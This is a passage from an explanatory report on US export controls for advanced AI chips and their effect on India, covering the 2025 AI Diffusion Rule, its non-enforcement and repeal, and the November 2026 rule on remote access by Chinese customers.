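Ajai Chowdhry, a founder of the Indian technology company HCL, told Digital Terminal that the restrictions brought back "the old licensing regime to haunt us again", and compared them with the export controls that India's space and nuclear programmes had faced. He feared that other Western countries and China would copy the US, and that controls on chip-making machines might come next. The comparison is partly fair, because Indian companies that had been free to import any number of H100s would have needed an exception or American permission. But the older controls he mentioned restricted programmes with military uses, whereas BIS left several routes open to commercial buyers and presumed approval until India had used up its allocation.

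Nasscom, the main trade body for India's software industry, does not appear to have taken a formal position. India Business & Trade's *US drops AI chip export rule, easing pressure on Indian cloud firms* reports that Indian cloud companies had worried about import restrictions, but most public accounts of their concerns were similarly general. These companies had the strongest practical reason to complain, because those of Yotta's size were too big for the small-order exception and would have found NVEU status expensive.

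American suppliers were blunter. Nvidia called the rule a "sweeping overreach" and said it would control technology already found in gaming computers, Outlook Business reported. Nvidia had a commercial interest, since the rule limited sales of its most valuable products in most of the world. Its point about gaming computers was weak, because BIS had made an exception for chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Oracle, which runs data centres, had argued earlier in January that the US would hand most of the world market to Chinese competitors. That prediction could not be tested, because the rule never took effect.

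### The Carnegie India meeting

On 10 April 2025 Carnegie India held a Track 1.5 meeting, which mixes official (Track 1) and unofficial (Track 2) diplomacy, to suggest policies for the TRUST roadmap. Indian and American officials attended, along with industry representatives, lawyers, civil-society groups and other experts. The meeting took place during Carnegie India's Global Technology Summit, which the Indian Foreign Ministry co-hosted.

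An executive from an American chip company told the meeting that India would soon exceed the 50,000-GPU cap. Chaudhuri and Mohanty recorded two reasons. The first was growing demand for newer chips to run AI models and agents at scale. The executive said India would reach the cap with roughly 17,000 of these chips because each one is more powerful. The second reason was the 7 per cent limit on American cloud companies, which could affect investment plans, particularly for companies that already had a large presence in India.

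The first reason is consistent with the rule. The country allocation would cover only 17,000 chips if each were nearly three times as powerful as an H100, which would put them between Nvidia's B200 and its later Blackwell Ultra in power. However, India would still have received the same total computing power.

The second reason does not support the executive's conclusion, because chips that a cloud company imported under its universal approval did not count towards India's cap of 50,000. The 7 per cent limit could have slowed foreign investment, but it would not have made India reach the cap any sooner. If anything, American companies that rented out chips in India would have reduced demand for chips that did count towards it.

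One recommendation from the meeting was that the US base the rule's caps on a country's population, use of AI and friendliness to the US. The other was to simplify the requirements, on the grounds that most of the companies concerned already had safeguards against chip trafficking.

The case for adjusting the caps for population was strong. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same basic allocation as Switzerland, with about nine million. "Friendliness" would have been harder to measure, and BIS could have answered that it already offered to double the allocation of governments that gave suitable assurances.

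Chaudhuri and Mohanty reported no calls to scrap controls altogether. They agreed with the rule's aims of stopping chip trafficking and keeping companies from moving AI training to hostile countries. They also listed obstacles of India's own making, including unreliable power distribution, slow approvals and telecom licensing rules.

### Were the limits reasonable?

American officials justified the rule mainly as a way to stay ahead of China. Sullivan said the stakes would be "just profound" if China rather than the United States determined the future of AI, according to Republic World's *Government Evaluates Impact of US AI Chip Restrictions on India's AI Vision* (2025). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo acknowledged that managing security risks "requires trade-offs". The administration also wanted to stop China from getting chips through third countries, according to Fortune's *Biden administration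 announces more AI chip export restrictions* (2025).

There was some evidence of a similar problem in India, though it involved Russia. Shah, in *New restrictions on AI chips into India but growth remains unaffected*, cited reports that an Indian company had bought 1,100 Nvidia chips from Malaysia and sold them to Russian buyers for $300 million. That would be more than $270,000 a chip, about eleven times the price Shah gives for an H100, so the 1,100 units were probably servers with several chips each. Either way, the case undercuts Chandak's argument that India was not a re-exporter. But a licence requirement with checks on the buyer would have addressed the same risk, so the case does not show that a cap was the right remedy.

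Shah, an economist writing in Business Standard, thought the rule made no important difference to India's growth. India earned $341 billion from services exports in 2023–24, mostly by working for foreign companies that would run their own AI data centres abroad. For domestic uses, Indian firms could rent servers overseas, import up to 1,700 H100s a year each, or buy less powerful chips such as the H20. He, too, mistook the NVEU ceiling for a limit that all Indian firms would share. The correct reading is more generous, which strengthens his case. But he assumed that India should concentrate on using AI, and the government had already decided to support Indian models as well.

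Sahu and Rao of the Takshashila Institution argued that the rule's limits were high enough for India's needs. They calculated that one approved Indian company could have built a cluster three times the size of xAI's Colossus, then the largest publicly known, with 100,000 H100s. That was far more than the IndiaAI Mission was planning. They therefore advised the government to seek NVEU approvals for strategic projects and to negotiate the necessary assurances with Washington.

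They also saw costs. American cybersecurity standards could strain smaller data-centre operators, and cutting out Chinese suppliers could complicate partnerships in other Indian industries. Indian companies that built to US requirements would have found it expensive to switch to other technology later. After the US dropped the rule, Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* maintained that Indian companies had had ways to get all the chips they needed, but added that the rule would have hurt future flows of capital and talent.

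Takshashila was right that the rule left ample room for chip imports for the first two years or so, but only companies that Washington approved could use that room, and BIS had not made clear what it would require from the Indian government. The complaints about uncertainty and compliance costs were therefore better founded than the warnings of an immediate shortage. Those warnings often relied on the wrong numbers, and some of the errors understated the restriction. The Mainstream, like Outlook Business, took the 50,000-chip cap to be annual, which made it look three times as generous as it was.

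### Calls for an Indian GPU

Chowdhry proposed that India respond to the rule by designing its own chips. He wanted engineers to build on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions that anyone can use without a licence fee, and on the Indian Institute of Technology Madras's existing work with it. He asked the government to raise its maximum design subsidy from ₹30 crore to between ₹50 crore and ₹150 crore and to open the scheme to all Indian companies. With that support, he said, India might create its own Nvidia or AMD within ten years. Sahu and Rao also recommended RISC-V, but as a long-term alternative to pursue alongside NVEU approvals.

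Vaishnaw was more ambitious about timing. He said in early 2025 that India might have its own GPU in three to five years, and he later discussed the idea with Nvidia, according to Storyboard18's *Ashwini Vaishnaw holds talks with Nvidia on sovereign GPU development in India*. The government did not adopt Chowdhry's larger subsidies at the time. When Shinde and Kale asked in March 2025 whether it would expand the scheme, Prasada described the existing terms: up to half of eligible design costs, capped at ₹15 crore, and a separate sales-based incentive, capped at ₹30 crore.

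A year later, Prasada reported that the government had approved 24 chip-design projects worth ₹900 crore in total. He said they covered areas such as video surveillance, drone detection, energy meters and satellite communications, but he did not list a GPU for AI data centres. The most advanced manufacturing process he mentioned was 12 nanometres, at Taiwan's TSMC, which is several generations behind the one used for the H100.

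Designing its own chips would not have freed India from American controls either. Hsiao pointed out that Indian designers would still need a leading foreign manufacturer, such as TSMC or Samsung, to make an advanced chip. In the same week as the AI Diffusion Rule, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on those manufacturers and published a list of approved chip designers. Companies not on the list could have trouble getting their chips made.

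## How did the rule end, and what applies to India now?

Indian companies can import advanced AI chips without an American licence in most cases, as they could before 2025. In practice they never lost that freedom, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026. On the same day it introduced a restriction that does affect India, which requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a modest amount of computing power to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo. The US Commerce Secretary could also end India's exemption from broader licensing by adding it to the list of places that need a licence.

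### The May 2025 announcement

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule. The main reasons given in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) are that the new requirements would have burdened American companies and stifled innovation, and that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS did not name India or any other country in that group. It planned to publish a regulation formalising the rescission and to issue a replacement rule, but gave no date for either.

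BIS released three guidance documents with the announcement. One warned about the consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that this warning relied on the "catch-all" controls in the export regulations, which can require a licence for goods that normally need none if the exporter knows the buyer will put them to certain dangerous uses. Cloud companies therefore had reason to be careful about Chinese customers, but BIS had not yet given them a numerical threshold.

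Another document covered Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend processors. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) gives the document's legal basis as General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in goods that are already tied to an export violation. An Indian company that could not get enough Nvidia chips would have taken a legal risk by turning to Huawei. The last document advised companies on how to stop buyers from diverting chips to prohibited destinations.

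The Indian trade publication India Business & Trade presented the announcement as a relief for cloud companies. The Takshashila Institution was less impressed, since it had never thought the quotas too small for India's needs. Both views were reasonable. Companies of Yotta's size gained the most, because they could now order thousands of H100s without using up a national allocation or paying to meet American security standards. Small buyers gained little, since the rule had already made an exception for them. Nobody knew what the replacement would look like, so it was hard to plan a data centre several years ahead.

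### Eighteen more months in the regulations

Kessler's instruction did not repeal the rule. The licence requirement for India would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until BIS published a new rule removing it. Exporters were relying on a promise about enforcement that BIS could have withdrawn.

The announcement was ambiguous, because BIS "announced" a rescission on its website but "initiated" one in the PDF version. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted the difference in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). GAO took up the matter after Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to it in November 2025. The Commerce Department told GAO that it had only started the process of repealing the rule.

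Warren's request concerned the Congressional Review Act, which requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to reject the rule using special procedures. Commerce had not treated its announcement as a rule.

In its decision of 12 May 2026, GAO found that the planned rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule was not yet a final action, because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to complete it. The rule therefore remained legally in effect, and India was still formally in Tier 2 a year after Commerce announced the plan. GAO also concluded that the order not to enforce the rule, made in the same announcement, was final and was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress.

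Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. It compared the order to a 2018 Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who crossed the border illegally, which GAO had not treated as a rule that needed to go to Congress. GAO rejected the comparison because the Justice Department had changed how it used its prosecutors without changing the immigration law or its penalties, while Commerce had suspended an entire set of licensing and reporting duties for everyone they covered. Commerce had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to argue that the order was an internal matter.

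The argument is persuasive, but GAO had no power to act on it. It could not make Commerce submit the order to Congress, resume enforcement or speed up the repeal, and the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing whether agencies have complied with it. Congress could have tried to overturn the non-enforcement policy with a resolution of disapproval, but President Trump would almost certainly have vetoed it, and even a successful resolution might not have made BIS pursue individual exporters. Nothing changed for Indian buyers. BIS confirmed in November 2026 that it had never enforced the rule.

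The delay left companies unsure which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule still applied after BIS stopped enforcing it, because the rule had reworked older licensing provisions, including those for buyers with Chinese parent companies. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that a supplier needed a licence to sell chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell to any company whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) suggested that Chinese firms might have been able to buy such chips without a licence for 18 months, though Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. In India, the guidance affected Chinese-owned subsidiaries but not Indian companies.

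### The November 2026 rule

BIS released the promised regulation on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, according to a press release from BIS (2026). It is an interim final rule, which means it applies before the public has had a chance to comment. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment.

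The new rule removed the worldwide licence requirement, several of its exceptions, and the control on the parameters of advanced AI models. India's country allocation also ended, since there was no longer a general licence requirement for it to limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept two parts of the old framework. One is the exception for chips going to manufacturers, and the other is the provision that lets the US control certain foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, whatever their destination. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and shipped to India therefore remains subject to US export law, even when the seller does not need a licence.

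BIS replaced the worldwide requirement with the earlier one for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. India is in none of these groups. BIS then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because they present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The analyst Ryan Fedasiuk described the four Asian countries as transshipment networks, meaning places that chips pass through on their way to someone else, according to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026).

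BIS left India off the list despite the reported resale of Nvidia hardware to Russia that Shah described. A supplier can therefore ship any number of H100s to an Indian-owned data centre without a licence, unless the owner or customers trigger another restriction. The usual controls on blacklisted buyers and on military and weapons uses still apply.

The list matters to Indian companies that do business in those five countries. If Reliance or Yotta wanted to build a data centre in Malaysia, its supplier would need a licence. A distributor that wanted to stock chips in Singapore for later sale to Indian customers would also need one. Suppliers do not need the additional licence for chips going to a company that is headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, as long as they report the shipments.

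BIS also made it harder for some chip designers to use advanced foreign factories. Manufacturers must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS reduced the ways to show this when the designer is in a place that needs a licence for AI chips. The change should not affect Indian-owned designers for now, which helps India because it hopes to develop its own GPU.

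All of this depends on India staying off the list. The Commerce Secretary can add any country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS has also warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Possible penalties include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system. If BIS added India on the same terms as the first five, American cloud companies could keep building there, but Indian-owned ones would have to apply for licences.

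### Chinese customers of Indian data centres

The new control on remote access applies worldwide, including in India. BIS had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in another country, a gap the new control closes.

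BIS controls the chips and has not declared that renting out computing power is an export. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies that are based in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parents are. D:5 includes China and Russia. "Knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs.

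The threshold is low:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 TPP per H100 ≈ 760 H100s

Two hundred of the Blackwell Ultra chips that Reliance is installing, at 60,000 TPP each, reach the same total. They would fill less than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks and supply about a third of one per cent of the computing power planned for Reliance's first 120 megawatts at Jamnagar.

The limit applies only to the computing power provided to restricted customers. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could serve Indian start-ups, banks and ministries without exceeding it, while a much smaller one could exceed it with a single Chinese client. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly describes the control as applying to data centres located in embargoed countries, which might lead an Indian operator to think it had nothing to do with India.

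The table shows how the rules would apply to some typical sales. It assumes that no other restriction applies.

| Chips going to | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| An Indian-owned data centre with no customers from D:5 countries or Macau | No, whatever its size |
| An American cloud company's data centre in India with no such customers | No, whatever its size |
| An Indian data centre that rents a total of 500 H100s to Chinese companies | No |
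| An Indian data centre that rents a total of 1,000 H100s to Chinese companies | Yes |
| A data centre in India owned by a Chinese company | Yes |

BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. An Indian data centre could run one for a Chinese retailer without it counting as restricted use.

BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, meaning those that share resources and balance workloads as a single system, so operators cannot avoid the limit just by spreading a customer's work over several sites. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve restricted customers from the rest. It also suggests commenting to BIS on the threshold and on how the agency adds up computing power.

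The control continues to apply after the chips arrive. If an Indian data centre starts with domestic customers and later takes on a large Chinese one, that change of use can require a licence. The control also covers sales within India, so an Indian server maker such as Netweb would need a licence to supply a data centre that it knew would exceed the limit.

For most Indian operators, the main burden will be checking who their customers are. BIS expects data centres and exporters to look for direct and indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau. The Indian subsidiary of a Chinese phone maker would count as a restricted customer, even though it is legally an Indian company. Suppliers to the IndiaAI Mission should find these checks easier than most, since the users the Mission subsidises are Indian.

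Data centres that were already over the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". This threat is effective because a data centre that loses access to new American chips soon falls behind its competitors. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements could be challenged.

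By 26 November, sellers of Nvidia chips were warning "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, not to rent computing power to Chinese companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* (2026). Indian companies such as Yotta and E2E also rent out computing power and can expect questions about Chinese customers when they order chips. Some suppliers may ask them to turn away Chinese customers altogether, which would be simpler than measuring how much each one uses.

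### What Washington has promised India

In February 2026, while the old rule was still in the regulations, the US and India said in a joint statement on trade that they would significantly increase trade in technology products, including GPUs and other equipment for data centres. They did not specify a number of chips or promise that India would be exempt from future controls.

Later that month, New Delhi hosted an international AI summit. There, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, brought up India's former second-tier status, which the Trump administration had already rejected. India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. The secretary of MeitY, the ministry's most senior civil servant, said in 2026 that the US had given India an assurance about access to AI.

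These are political commitments, and an exporter cannot use any of them in place of a licence. Singapore was one of the first countries to join Pax Silica, in December 2025, but less than a year later BIS put it on the list of countries to which exports need a licence.

India's good relations with Washington could still help it. The Commerce Secretary has to consult the State Department or the White House before adding a country to the list, and officials there may not want to penalise a partner they have just courted. But India would have little legal recourse if it were added. BIS gave the five countries on the list only three days between releasing the rule and putting it into effect.
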